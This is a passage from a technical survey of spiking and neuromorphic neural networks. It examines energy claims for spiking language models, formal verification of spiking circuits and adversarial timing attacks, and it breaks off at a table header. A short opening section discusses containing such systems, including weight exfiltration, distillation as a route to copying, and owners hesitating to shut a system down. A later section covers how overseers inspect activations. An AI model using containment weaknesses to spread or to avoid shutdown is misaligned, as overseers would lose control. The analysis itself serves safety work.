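Safety testing would be slower too. Developers can test a digital model by running thousands of copies at once, and a test that damages one copy doesn't harm the others. With a single analogue device, they have to run the tests one after another, and keep learning switched off because the tests may otherwise change the system. Fast circuits make up for some of this, since one that settles in a microsecond could in principle answer up to a million test inputs per second.

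The same limits make a system easier to contain. No one can steal it by copying a file, and it cannot spread to other computers by sending out its own weights. If no one has distilled it, destroying the device destroys the only copy. Separate devices also can't combine what they have learned by averaging their weights, which slows the spread of both harmful and useful knowledge.

Distillation weakens this protection because anyone who can query the system enough can train an imitation. The owner also has more reason to hesitate before shutting the system down, since a mistake could permanently erase what it has learned.

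## Spiking language models and the test of the energy claim

Spiking language models are far larger than the circuits that learn through their own physics. The largest one described here has 76 billion weights, but its developers trained and tested it on GPUs. Such models are meant to save a lot of energy when run on hardware designed for spikes. Most of the published savings are calculated, not measured, and they depend heavily on which uses of energy are counted.

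### SpikingBrain

The best-known family of spiking language models comes from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights and another with 76 billion, of which about 12 billion are active for any one token. The team built both by modifying an ordinary open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and training the result on about 150 billion tokens, roughly 2 per cent of what training from scratch would need. They used hundreds of MetaX GPUs, partly to show that this kind of work does not depend on Nvidia.

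Spikes replace the activations that enter the model's large matrix multiplications. The program averages the sizes of these activations, ignoring their signs, and sets a threshold at a third of the average. It then divides each activation $x$ by the threshold $\theta$ and rounds to a whole number:

$$n = \text{round}\left(\frac{x}{\theta}\right), \qquad \theta = \frac{\text{mean}\,|x|}{3}$$

A chip could send $n$ as $n$ spikes, but large numbers would take many time steps. The code behind SpikingBrain's energy figures sends the binary digits of $n$ instead, so a spike is worth 1 at the first step, 2 at the second and 4 at the third. Negative numbers produce negative spikes. The table shows four activations with an average size of 0.6, which gives a threshold of 0.2.

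| Activation | Whole number | Step worth 1 | Step worth 2 | Step worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 7 | + | + | + |
| −0.80 | −4 | silent | silent | − |
| 0.18 | 1 | + | silent | silent |
| 0.02 | 0 | silent | silent | silent |

Five of the twelve positions hold a spike, so 58 per cent are silent. In the 7-billion-weight model, 69 per cent of positions are silent. An activation in that model needs 1.13 spikes on average, and 18.4 per cent of activations need none.

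These neurons have little in common with the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. They don't leak, they keep no potential from one token to the next, and their time steps are only positions in a binary number. Engineers routinely round activations to whole numbers to reduce the computing resources ordinary networks need. On a GPU, SpikingBrain computes with the whole numbers directly and never produces a spike.

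Spikes also do not explain the model's most striking result, a first word more than 100 times sooner than Qwen2.5-7B after a prompt of 4 million tokens. An ordinary language model compares each token with every earlier one, an operation called attention, and the time this takes grows with the square of the prompt's length. In half its layers, the 7-billion-weight SpikingBrain instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, and in the other half it compares each token with only the last 4,000 or so. Pan and colleagues measured a 26.5-fold speed-up at 1 million tokens and extrapolated the figure for 4 million. When they tested the changes separately on a smaller model, the attention changes cut the wait for a first word after a 128,000-token prompt from 12.6 seconds to 4.7, while spike coding left it at 12.6.

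### SpikingBrain2.0 and its simulated circuit

*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, a model with 5 billion weights converted from Qwen3-4B in about 4,700 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. Each activation now has seven time steps, of which 64 per cent are silent on average. That leaves 2.5 spikes per activation, more than twice as many as in the first model.

The conversion preserved general knowledge better than difficult reasoning. On a mathematics competition from 2024, the version trained to reason step by step scored 33.3 per cent, against 76.7 for the equivalent Qwen model. Further training raised the score to 46.7. The conversion also weakened retrieval from long texts, with a score of 50.9 against 62.3 on a test using 32,000 tokens.

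To test the energy claim, Pan and colleagues designed a circuit that adds weights when spikes arrive and a conventional circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers. They simulated both down to individual logic gates, using real inputs from the network. At 500 megahertz, the spiking circuit drew 317 milliwatts and the conventional one drew 593. The spiking circuit took up 71 per cent less area, because adders are much smaller than multipliers.

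This is better evidence than a count of operations, but it compares power, not energy per multiplication. The spiking circuit receives the digits of each activation one after another. If it needs seven clock cycles for work that the conventional circuit does in one, it uses 3.7 times more energy. Pan and colleagues do not report how long each circuit took, so the simulation supports the claim about area more strongly than the claim about energy.

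### Language models on Loihi 2

Intel researchers and academic colleagues instead used a *MatMul-free* model with 370 million weights. Such models, named after the matrix multiplications they avoid, restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so the hardware can add or subtract an activation instead of multiplying it. They also replace attention with a running state that each neuron updates by itself, which suits a chip whose neurons keep their own memory.

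On Loihi 2, the activations are 16-bit whole numbers, which graded spikes can carry from neuron to neuron. The model is therefore more "neuromorphic-ready" than strictly spiking. About 35 per cent of its weights are zero, which saves calculations but no memory, because a list of the non-zero weights would take more room than the full table. In the developers' tests on a GPU, rounding the model for the chip did not reduce its accuracy.

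*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* describes running one block of the model on one chip. The speed and energy figures for the whole model are estimates from this preliminary work. The table compares them with figures for other hardware, all for a single user and sequences of 500 tokens. "Llama" in the table means a Llama-type model with 400 million weights, and the Jetson is the small Nvidia computer from the object-recognition test.

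| Model and hardware | Tokens per second, writing | Millijoules per token, writing | Tokens per second, reading | Millijoules per token, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free, Loihi 2 (estimated) | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| MatMul-free, H100 | 13.4 | 10,100 | 11,400 | 6.1 |
| Llama, Jetson | 14.3 | 723 | 849 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2, 500 million weights, Jetson | 13.4 | 791 | 627 | 17.9 |

The 25-fold energy advantage over the H100 in generating text is weak evidence of Loihi 2's efficiency. At two bytes each, the model's weights fill 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read in about a quarter of a millisecond, but the H100 took 75 milliseconds per token. It also drew only about 135 of its 700 watts, so it spent most of the time waiting for software.

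The Jetson is a fairer comparison, and Loihi 2's advantage over it is roughly twofold. Even this comparison favours Loihi 2, because the Jetson's models used 16-bit numbers throughout. Rounding their weights to 8 bits would halve the data the Jetson has to fetch and might remove much of the difference. Qwen2 also performs much better, averaging 51.1 per cent on six language tests, compared with 39.6 for the MatMul-free model. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) repeats a claim that several Loihi 2 chips use up to ten times less energy than edge GPUs, but the largest energy ratio against a Jetson in the 2025 results is about five.

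A later project made the activations themselves sparse. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a 370-million-weight model that needs, on average, 20 per cent of the dense version's multiplications, and 31 per cent in its busiest block. The estimated gain over the dense version, in both speed and energy efficiency, is 3.5-fold for reading a prompt and 5.4-fold for generating text. Reading gains less because tokens follow one another through the chips as on an assembly line, so the busiest block limits the speed. These estimates come from applying a formula to measurements of the dense model on 24 Loihi chips, not from running the sparse model.

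The next table sets the models beside ordinary ones. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Weights | Test | Score | Ordinary model and score | Basis of the energy claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | 7 billion | MMLU | 65.8 | Qwen2.5-7B, 74.2 | Count of operations |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 76 billion | MMLU | 73.6 | Qwen2.5-7B, 75.3 | Count of operations |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | MMLU | 69.0 | Qwen3-4B, 73.1 | Simulated circuit |
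| MatMul-free | 370 million | Average of six tests | 39.6 | Transformer of equal size, 41.1 | Estimate from a partial implementation |

Qwen2.5-7B has two scores because the tests used different software. The three SpikingBrain scores were measured before spike coding was applied, which lowers the first two models' scores by another one or two points on average and the third's by about half a point. The 76-billion-weight model still scores lower than the much smaller model it was built from.

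### Counting only the arithmetic

The usual energy estimate multiplies the number of operations by the energy each one uses. For SpikingBrain, Pan and colleagues use figures for chips made with an old 45-nanometre process. Multiplying two 8-bit integers and adding the result to a total takes 0.23 picojoules, while the same operation with 16-bit floating-point numbers takes 1.5. An 8-bit addition takes 0.03 picojoules, so at 1.13 spikes per activation, a spiking connection uses 1.13 × 0.03 = 0.034 picojoules. That is 6.8 times less than the 8-bit multiply-and-add and about 43 times less than the 16-bit one.

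The larger ratio is misleading because most of it comes from rounding, which an ordinary network can do just as well. Only the ratio of 6.8 reflects the change from multiplications to spikes.

By this method, spiking uses less energy as long as each connection carries fewer than about 7.7 spikes per inference (0.23 ÷ 0.03). Many papers use 32-bit figures for the same generation of chips, about 4.6 picojoules for a multiply-and-add and 0.9 for an addition, which puts the limit at about five. A plain rate code can easily exceed either limit because it needs 12 spikes to send the number 12. SpikingBrain's binary code needs two.

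Even the arithmetic estimate is optimistic, because a layer adds up thousands of 8-bit weights and the total does not fit in 8 bits. If a wide enough addition uses 0.09 picojoules instead of 0.03, the energy rises to 0.10 picojoules for a spiking connection and 0.29 for a multiply-and-add, and the spiking advantage falls from 6.8 times to 2.9 times.

### Adding the memory

A fuller estimate also charges for moving data. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which estimates the energy of spiking models that write by gradually refining blocks of text, counts both the operations and the memory transfers. In simplified form,

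$$E = N_{\text{ops}}\,E_{\text{ops}} + N_{\text{bits}}\,E_{\text{data}}$$

where $N_{\text{ops}}$ is the number of operations per token, $N_{\text{bits}}$ the number of bits fetched from memory, and the two energies are the cost of one operation and of one bit.

The second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose reading a one-byte weight takes 1 picojoule from memory on the same chip and 100 picojoules from a separate memory chip. These are round, illustrative numbers, but the gap between them is realistic. The table applies them to one SpikingBrain connection, with all energies in picojoules.

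| Costs included | Ordinary 8-bit network | Spiking network | Spiking advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.23 | 0.034 | 6.8 |
| Weight read on the chip, once per active input | 1.23 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| Weight read on the chip, once per spike | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.1 |
| As above, plus 2 picojoules per spike to read and rewrite the potential | 1.23 | 3.42 | 0.4 |
| Weight read from a separate chip, once per active input | 100.2 | 81.6 | 1.2 |

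The result depends on how often the hardware accesses memory. If it reads a weight once and keeps it for all of an activation's spikes, spiking retains some advantage. If it handles each time step separately, it rereads the weight for every spike. The chip in the fourth row also reads and writes the receiving neuron's potential in memory each time a spike arrives. A conventional circuit can keep its running total beside the multiplier, so it doesn't need these extra accesses, and in this example it uses a little over a third of the energy of the spiking one.

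The last row is for a large model whose weights do not fit on the chip. Nearly all the energy goes into fetching weights, so the energy used for arithmetic hardly matters. The spiking network's remaining advantage comes from the 18.4 per cent of activations that are zero, because the chip does not have to fetch their weights. But the ordinary network has the same zeros if it rounds its activations the same way. A conventional chip that skips zeros, as Cerebras's does, would need 81.8 picojoules, practically the same as the spiking chip.

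Yan, Bai and Wong made this kind of comparison systematically in *Reconsidering the energy efficiency of spiking neural networks*. They match a rate-coded spiking network with an ordinary network whose activations have just enough bits to represent the same values, and they include the energy used to move data. On typical neuromorphic hardware, with five to ten time steps, the spiking network uses less energy only if its neurons fire in fewer than about 6.4 per cent of those steps. That allows at most 0.64 spikes per neuron in an inference, a far stricter limit than five. Neurons in SpikingBrain and its successor fire in 31 and 36 per cent of time steps. These models use a binary code rather than a rate code, so the 6.4 per cent limit does not apply to them exactly, but their firing rates are far above it.

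### How the defenders reply

Pan and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They describe their estimate as idealised and list what it leaves out. Memory chips deliver data in blocks, so fetching an active weight also fetches any inactive weights in the same block. Circuits without a common clock need extra signals to coordinate. The number of spikes also varies with the text and the layer.

They propose designing the model and the hardware together. Engineers could identify which activations are usually silent and group the corresponding weights in memory, so that the chip can skip whole blocks. Simpler coordination circuits would reduce the overhead. These proposals are reasonable, but they are for a chip that does not exist yet.

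Another reply is that neuromorphic chips keep weights beside the neurons, which avoids energy-intensive fetches altogether. Loihi 2 does this, and it probably explains much of its advantage over the Jetson. But this is an argument for local memory rather than spikes, because IBM's NorthPole gets its large savings on language models the same way while using ordinary numbers.

The strongest reply is that sparsity can still improve. How often a network fires depends on how engineers train it, and few have trained networks to fire less. Aliyev, Lopez and Adegbija (2026), in *Surrogates, Spikes, and Sparsity*, tested this on an FPGA with data from event cameras. Their circuit skips silent neurons, so its running time depends on the number of spikes. Changing the surrogate gradient used in training shortened the running time by up to 12 per cent. Switching to a neuron model that needs more arithmetic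 per update shortened it by up to 28 per cent, because the network then fired less. Accuracy did not reliably predict which version would run fastest. The experiment was about the speed of small vision networks, but the sparse Loihi model suggests that language models also have room to improve.

### Measurements on hardware

*SymbolicLight V2* (2026) comes closer to measuring sparsity in a working language model. Its model combines spikes with ordinary numbers and runs on an FPGA card. The paper compares runs of the same weights with and without skipping unneeded weights and cached results. Skipping raised the writing speed by 35.5 per cent and reduced the card's estimated energy per token by 27.6 per cent.

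Nearly all of that saving comes from finishing sooner. At constant power, a system that generates tokens 35.5 per cent faster uses 26.2 per cent less energy per token, so the card's power must have stayed almost the same. The saving depends on the card having a high fixed power draw, and it is small compared with the factors of 7 and 43 that come from counting operations. The project also ran the model on four ARM processor cores and measured 9 to 10 watts at the wall socket. This measurement includes the power supply and the rest of the board, which estimates usually omit.

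*A modality-aware benchmark reveals when spiking neural networks benefit edge sensing* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of 2026 outside language. It covers 4,662 evaluations on 24 datasets, using seven ordinary devices, such as phones and a Raspberry Pi, and simulations of four neuromorphic platforms. The energy advantage of spiking networks ranged from 1.27-fold for ordinary images to 29.58-fold for event sensors, whose data are sparse. On ordinary devices, however, the spiking networks took 1.6 to 3 times as long because they process each input over several time steps. They also tended to use more memory.

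The largest energy figure, a 29.58-fold saving for event sensors, needs caution. The spiking networks took about three times as long on ordinary devices, so if the saving came from the same runs, the device would have had to draw about 90 times less power while running them. That is hard to believe of a phone, so the energy figures may rest partly on counts of operations. It is still plausible that the largest saving would be on event data, since they give a spiking network the most work to skip.

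The same benchmark also found an advantage in accuracy, separate from energy use. In recognising hand gestures from radio signals, the best spiking network scored 95.1 per cent and the best conventional one 72.5 per cent. A leaky neuron smooths out rapid fluctuations, and in radio signals the noise changes fast while most of the useful information changes slowly.

NeuroBench, a framework developed by a large group of university and industry researchers, tries to make such results comparable by separating two kinds of evidence. Its algorithm track, which works on any computer, records a model's accuracy, its memory footprint, the share of its activations that are zero and the number of operations it needs, counting multiply-and-adds separately from plain additions. Its system track requires researchers to run a set task on the actual hardware and measure accuracy, time and energy together.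 SpikingBrain's figures would belong in the algorithm track. Separating the tracks prevents a count of additions from being mistaken for a measured energy saving, but the comparison is still unfair if the conventional baseline runs on slow software, as it did on the H100.

### One input at a time

Language models in data centres usually serve many users at once, which changes the energy comparison. A GPU can fetch a weight once and use it for every user in the batch. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured energy use on H100 and H200 GPUs. They divided each request's energy into a fixed amount for reading the prompt and starting up, and a further amount for each new token. Larger batches spread energy over more tokens. They also note that a longer answer can lower the average energy per token while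 raising the total, so a fair comparison needs to keep prompt and answer lengths the same.

*The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) relates the energy used per token on newer Nvidia GPUs to the bytes the chip moves and the time it takes. Batching reduces both for each user, which is why NorthPole's energy advantage over the H100 shrank as the number of users rose.

Batching also makes sparsity less useful. A chip can skip loading a weight only if the matching activation is zero for every user in the batch. With one user, SpikingBrain's hardware could skip 18.4 per cent of its weights. If the zeros are independent across users, it could skip only 3.4 per cent with two users and practically none with ten.

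The Loihi 2 results show a similar effect within a single prompt, since a GPU can read many tokens in parallel. With 500 tokens, the H100 needed 6.1 millijoules per token for the MatMul-free model, more than Loihi 2's 3.7. With 16,000 tokens, the H100 needed 0.9 millijoules per token, a quarter of what Loihi 2 used, and read them 13 times faster than Loihi 2. Loihi 2 used about 110 times more energy to write a token than to read one, presumably because most of its chips are idle while a token passes through the others.

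Neuromorphic hardware is therefore most promising for a device that handles one stream of sparse data and must respond immediately, such as a robot, a hearing aid or a camera pointed at a scene that rarely changes. The benefit has been measured for the object recogniser on Loihi 2. A small language model on a private device might also benefit, although the evidence so far suggests a gain of only about a factor of two. No published measurement here shows that spikes save energy for a dense model serving many people from a data centre.

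### Inspecting a spiking language model

SpikingBrain is as easy to inspect as an ordinary model because its spikes encode whole numbers. An overseer can run the whole-number version on a GPU, save or change any activation, and expect the same results from a digital spiking chip that adds the numbers exactly. The match is less certain for the MatMul-free model, since tests on Loihi 2 showed "close alignment" with the GPU version, not identical values.

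The new forms of attention make a bigger difference than the spikes. An ordinary model keeps a separate cache entry for every earlier token, so an inspector can delete one entry and see whether the answer changes. A running summary adds all the tokens into one table of fixed size, so the inspector cannot simply take one out. To test what a sentence contributed, the inspector has to remove it from the prompt and run the model again. But the summary does not grow with the conversation, so it is much easier to save and restore the model in the middle of a long task.

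## Proving what a spiking network will do

Running a network on test inputs shows only how it behaves on those inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a property for every input in a stated range, for example that a motor controller never outputs more than 5 volts. Researchers have done this for spiking networks, but exact methods have handled networks of at most about a hundred neurons, and methods that handle larger networks prove less about them.

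### How time multiplies the cases

An ordinary network with ten binary inputs has 1,024 possible input patterns, and a computer can try them all. A spiking network receives new inputs at every step, so over eight steps ten binary inputs can form 2⁸⁰ patterns, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 38 million years.

The number of possible activity patterns inside the network also grows with each time step. Every neuron either fires or stays silent at each step, so 50 neurons over eight steps have 400 either-or outcomes. The most common unit in an ordinary network is the ReLU, which outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. Fifty ReLUs have only 50 either-or outcomes, because each unit computes once. Most combinations of outcomes can never occur, and a good verification program rules out many at a time.

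### One neuron as a set of constraints

A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that none exist. To use one, an engineer has to write the network as constraints. Take a neuron with a leak factor of 0.9, a threshold of 1 and two binary inputs, *a* with a weight of 0.7 and *b* with a weight of 0.35. If a spike subtracts the threshold, the potentials at the first two steps are

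$$U_1 = 0.7a_1 + 0.35b_1, \qquad U_2 = 0.9U_1 + 0.7a_2 + 0.35b_2 - S_1$$

where $S_1$ is 1 if the neuron fires at step one and 0 otherwise. The constraints also have to say when the neuron fires. Many solvers accept only sums and inequalities, with no "if", so engineers use a constant larger than any potential that can occur. Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, do this for a slightly different neuron. Here a constant of 2 is enough:

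$$U_t \le 1 + 2S_t, \qquad U_t > 1 - 2(1 - S_t)$$

When $S_t$ is 0, the left-hand inequality keeps the potential at or below 1, and the right-hand one only requires it to exceed −1, which it always does. When $S_t$ is 1, the potential has to exceed 1. So $S_t$ is 1 exactly when the neuron fires.

To prove a claim, the engineer adds its opposite to the list and asks the solver for a solution. Suppose the claim is that the neuron never fires unless *a* arrives at least once. The opposite is that $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 0 and the neuron fires anyway. Then $U_1$ is at most 0.35 and $U_2$ is at most 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.665, both below the firing threshold. No solution exists, so the claim holds for every input pattern, and the solver didn't have to try any of them.

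A second claim might be that the neuron fires only when *a* and *b* arrive together. This time the solver finds a counterexample in which *a* arrives at both steps and *b* at neither. The potential is 0.7 at step one and 0.63 + 0.7 = 1.33 at step two, so the neuron fires. Testing each step separately would have missed this, because the spike depends on the potential left over from the step before.

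Simple bounds are rarely enough to prove or disprove a property of a larger network. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one where a particular neuron fires at a particular step and one where it does not. Each split can double the work. Solvers can also help explain a single decision by showing which input spikes were enough to force it.

### Exploring every state of a small circuit

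The earliest proofs about spiking networks used timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks that determine when a system may change state. Each neuron is one automaton, and a spike is a message to the others. A program called a model checker then explores every combination of states the circuit can reach. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) describes how De Maria's group had earlier used this method to check basic behaviour, such as whether a neuron fires regularly under constant input. The group also verified circuits of a few neurons and used the model checker's counterexamples to correct a network's weights.

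Gupta and colleagues consider timed automata impractical for real controllers because the number of combinations grows too fast. One project they describe modelled a spiking controller together with the machine it controlled, and ran into the same limit. Its developers suggested statistical testing for anything larger.

Nerve cells do not respond identically every time, so *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) uses neurons that fire with a probability that rises with their potential. After a spike, a neuron stays silent for a short recovery period and is then less likely to fire for a while. The model checker PRISM calculates the probability that a property holds.

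PRISM's checks were quick because the circuits tested were tiny. For a single neuron, it took 45 milliseconds to prove that a recovery period follows every spike. For two neurons that inhibit each other, it took 372 milliseconds to prove that, with probability 1, the second eventually falls silent for good while the first keeps firing. Confirming that the second neuron is always silent after step 100 took 165 milliseconds.

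Yao and colleagues hope to verify larger networks by using contracts between their parts. A contract states what a part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Suppose one part guarantees that it will respond to an input spike within three steps with a probability of at least 0.95, and the next part guarantees the same with a probability of at least 0.9, whatever happened before. The two parts connected in a chain will then respond within six steps with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and proving this doesn't require exploring their combined states. Feedback is harder, because each part's assumptions then depend on the other part's guarantees. Verification with contracts is still more a goal than a result, and Zandian Jazi and colleagues also list it as future work.

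### Merging states

In June 2026, Zandian Jazi and colleagues released CogSpike, a tool that simplifies each neuron. It rounds the connection weights, which run from −100 to 100, to whole numbers from −3 to 3, so each neuron has far fewer possible potentials. A model checker can also treat two states as one if they lead to the same behaviour, but a crude version of this would ignore how strong each connection is, while rounding keeps an approximate value. The table shows how many states PRISM could reach in circuits of different sizes.

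| Circuit | Original weights, no recovery period | Original weights, with recovery period | Rounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 neuron | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Chain of 2 | 23 | 246 | 11 |
| Chain of 3 | 275 | 13,180 | 28 |
| Chain of 4 | 6,917 | 362,289 | 88 |
| Diamond of 5 | 1,511 | out of memory | 98 |

Zandian Jazi and colleagues calculate that rounding reduces the number of states about 17-fold per neuron, or 89,500-fold for a chain of four, including states the circuit can never reach. Counting only reachable states, the reduction for the chain of four is about 4,100-fold compared with the version that has recovery periods, and 79-fold compared with the version without them. They estimate that, within a memory limit of 2 gigabytes, rounding lets them verify chains of up to eight neurons instead of four with recovery periods, and more than ten instead of five or six without. They give state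 counts but no running times.

Rounding also weakens the proof, because the rounded neuron sometimes behaves differently from the original. If a neuron has a threshold of 80 and receives a spike through a weight of 80, it should fire. After rounding, the weight becomes 2 and the threshold 3, so it does not fire. Rounding can also make a neuron fire when it should not. Two weights of 50 add up to less than a threshold of 120, but they round to 2 each and the threshold rounds to 4, so the rounded neuron fires.

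Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that such errors happen only near the threshold, but the range is wide. For a neuron with two inputs and a threshold of 100, the rounded version is certain to match the original only if the total input in a step is below about 67 or above about 167. Guaranteeing that a neuron still fires when its input exceeds the threshold by 10 would require weights ranging from −20 to 20, which would bring back many of the states. The tool gives one exact guarantee, that a neuron below its threshold never fires if it receives no more input. This is a modest result, since the original leaky neuron has the same property.

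### Checking controllers with a solver

Gupta and colleagues used a solver on networks that control machines. They converted five ordinary networks from verification competitions to spiking form. Three balance pendulums, and two keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The neurons send whole-number spikes, much like the graded spikes on Loihi 2. For example, a potential of 4.6 with a threshold of 1 produces a spike of 4 and leaves 0.6 for the next step. The spiking network's output is an average over all its steps, so more steps bring it closer to the original network's output.

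The property to prove was that the spiking network's output never leaves the original network's output range, which an existing tool had already calculated. The program adds steps until the average error is small enough. It then tries 500 random inputs and calls the solver only if none of them produces an output outside that range. The table shows four of the controllers, each at the largest number of steps tested. For the unsafe ones, the time includes finding how far the output can actually go.

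| Controller | Hidden neurons | Steps | Result | Time on a laptop processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inverted pendulum | 10 | 10 | Safe | 0.07 seconds |
| Double pendulum | 50 | 6 | Safe | 3.7 seconds |
| Single pendulum | 50 | 20 | Unsafe | 2.8 hours |
| Cruise control, three hidden layers | 60 | 5 | Unsafe | 2.2 hours |

The single pendulum shows most clearly how adding time steps lengthens the calculation. Finding its output range took 0.2 seconds with four steps, 68 seconds with ten and 2.8 hours with twenty. A cruise controller with five hidden layers took 6.6 hours with only four steps.

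The same pendulum shows that a low average error does not guarantee that the output stays within its limits. With 19 steps, the mean squared error was only 0.001, but the output could reach −0.529, above the limit of −0.543. Adding a step raised the worst case to −0.510. The double pendulum met an initial error target of 0.4 with three steps, but it needed a fourth to keep its output within the permitted range.

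A "safe" result covers only one output from a limited set of starting positions, and it does not prove that the pendulum stays upright. An "unsafe" result may be harmless if the output is only slightly outside the original network's range. Gupta and colleagues leave the engineer to judge whether it is, and they plan to include the machine itself in later proofs.

### Carrying bounds through the network

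Solvers become slow because they search for an exact answer. A faster method calculates only the lowest and highest value each neuron could have and passes those limits from layer to layer. In *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted two such methods from ordinary networks and called them S-IBP and S-CROWN.

S-IBP works forwards from the input and can report possible spikes that cannot happen. Suppose that in the example neuron *a* arrives at step one only, and *b* may or may not arrive at each step. The potential at step one is either 0.7 or 1.05, so the neuron may fire then. In Liang and colleagues' networks a spike resets the potential to zero, so the potential carried into step two is either zero or 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Adding *b* gives at most 0.98, so the neuron cannot fire at step two. But S-IBP records only that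 the potential left after step one lies between 0 and the threshold. By that record, the potential could be as high as 0.9 after the leak, and *b* could raise it to 1.25, so the method reports a possible spike. These false alarms build up over layers and steps.

S-CROWN works backwards from the output and keeps more of the connection between potentials and spikes. For a potential $U$ between 0.7 and 1.05, it replaces the all-or-nothing spike $S$ with straight-line limits:

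$$0 \le S \le \frac{U - 0.7}{0.3}$$

A low potential then still rules out a spike. The calculation takes longer, so Liang and colleagues first run S-IBP to find each neuron's range.

They used the bounds to train image classifiers to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. The largest networks had more than 15,000 neurons, going by their dimensions. Each round of training took 7.7 times as long as usual, even though the bounds covered only three time steps instead of the normal ten. With more steps, the bounds probably became too loose to help.

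The table shows the results for the larger type of network under the strongest attack tested. Each figure is the percentage of 300 test examples that the network got wrong.

| Data | Normal input, before | Normal input, after | Under attack, before | Under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 4.0 | 50.7 | 13.0 |
| Clothing | 10.3 | 16.7 | 52.3 | 34.3 |
| Digits from an event camera | 1.3 | 4.3 | 49.0 | 12.0 |

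Training with bounds clearly helped, but it also caused more errors on normal inputs. Liang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee robustness for either type of input. For event data, they can check the bounds only after choosing which spikes might change, and there are too many possible choices. For ordinary images, a program turns each pixel into random spikes, so almost any spike pattern could occur. These networks are by far the largest described here, but the only evidence for their robustness is that attacks on them failed.

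### Why ordinary networks are easier

Verification is much more advanced for ordinary networks than for spiking ones. The best tools can prove that an image classifier with millions of weights will give the same answer if every pixel changes slightly, although proofs about large language models are not yet possible. Gupta and colleagues drew on this work by taking their safe ranges from a tool for ordinary networks.

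Besides adding time steps, spiking makes a network harder to verify because a neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. If the input to a ReLU lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output lies between 0 and 0.01, so a small uncertainty stays small. If a spiking neuron with a threshold of 1 has a potential between 0.99 and 1.01, its output may be 0 or 1. Narrowing the range doesn't help until it no longer includes the threshold.

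### What ordinary testing misses

In *Time Is All It Takes*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked spiking networks by changing only when existing spikes arrived. Most robustness tests instead change the brightness of an image or add and remove spikes. On event-camera recordings of hand gestures, moving fewer than 2 per cent of the spikes misled the networks more than 90 per cent of the time. A monitor that counted spikes would not have detected the attack, because the totals stayed the same.

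Event cameras make small timing errors, so the result is relevant even without an attacker. But the 2 per cent figure limits how many spikes move, not how far, so it is not evidence that tiny random delays would do the same damage. The attacker also had full knowledge of the network. Networks that received the number of events in each time bin were more robust than those that received only whether an event had occurred. Yu and colleagues also tested networks trained specifically to resist timing changes, and conclude that current defences struggle.

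In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) looked at much smaller changes. The classifier recognises 35 spoken commands and has 3.3 million weights. Its input records how many spikes arrive in each 5-millisecond interval. Dikmen took 100 recordings and tried every way of moving one count to a neighbouring interval, 725,070 changes in all.

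On average, the changes raised accuracy from 84.00 to 84.54 per cent, because they corrected more errors than they introduced. But of the 84 recordings the network had classified correctly, 13 could be misclassified after a single move, and five of those accounted for 93 per cent of the harmful moves. A developer who reported only accuracy would have missed a few commands that the network recognised very unreliably.

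For the other 71 recordings, the experiment amounts to a proof, because it tested every change of this kind. The proof covers only single moves. With about 7,250 moves per recording, there are roughly 26 million pairs, so testing them all for 100 recordings would take 2.6 billion runs. A targeted search is quicker but less reliable, so a failed attack is poor evidence that a network is robust. Dikmen ranked the moves by how much they seemed likely to affect the answer, and still had to test 73 per cent of the moves for the 84 recordings to find all 13 weak ones.

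### Are spiking networks naturally robust?

Some researchers have suggested that spiking networks naturally resist interference. A threshold removes any change too small to cause or prevent a spike, and a leak can reduce random noise, as with the radio signals in Du and colleagues' benchmark. A deliberate attack differs from random noise because it targets the neurons whose spiking is easiest to change.

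*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the weak points are neurons whose potentials lie close to the threshold. If the threshold is 1, a neuron at 0.99 spikes after a push of just over 0.01, while a neuron at 0.5 requires a push about fifty times as large. The paper's defence, threshold guarding, adds a penalty during training for every potential near the threshold. It also adds noise to the neurons, so that a small push changes the probability of a spike only slightly. The number of neurons near the threshold fell by about 40 per cent. Having fewer such neurons might also make a network easier to verify, since they loosen the bounds.

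In *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the defence again in October 2026. An attack on a spiking network needs a surrogate gradient, just as training does, and a poorly chosen surrogate makes the attack weak. They tried many surrogates and reported the most damaging attack. The table shows the percentage of small colour photographs that the same type of network classified correctly in each team's tests. Adversarial training means including attacked images in the training data.

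| Defence | Tested by | Normal images | Single-step attack | Ten-step attack |
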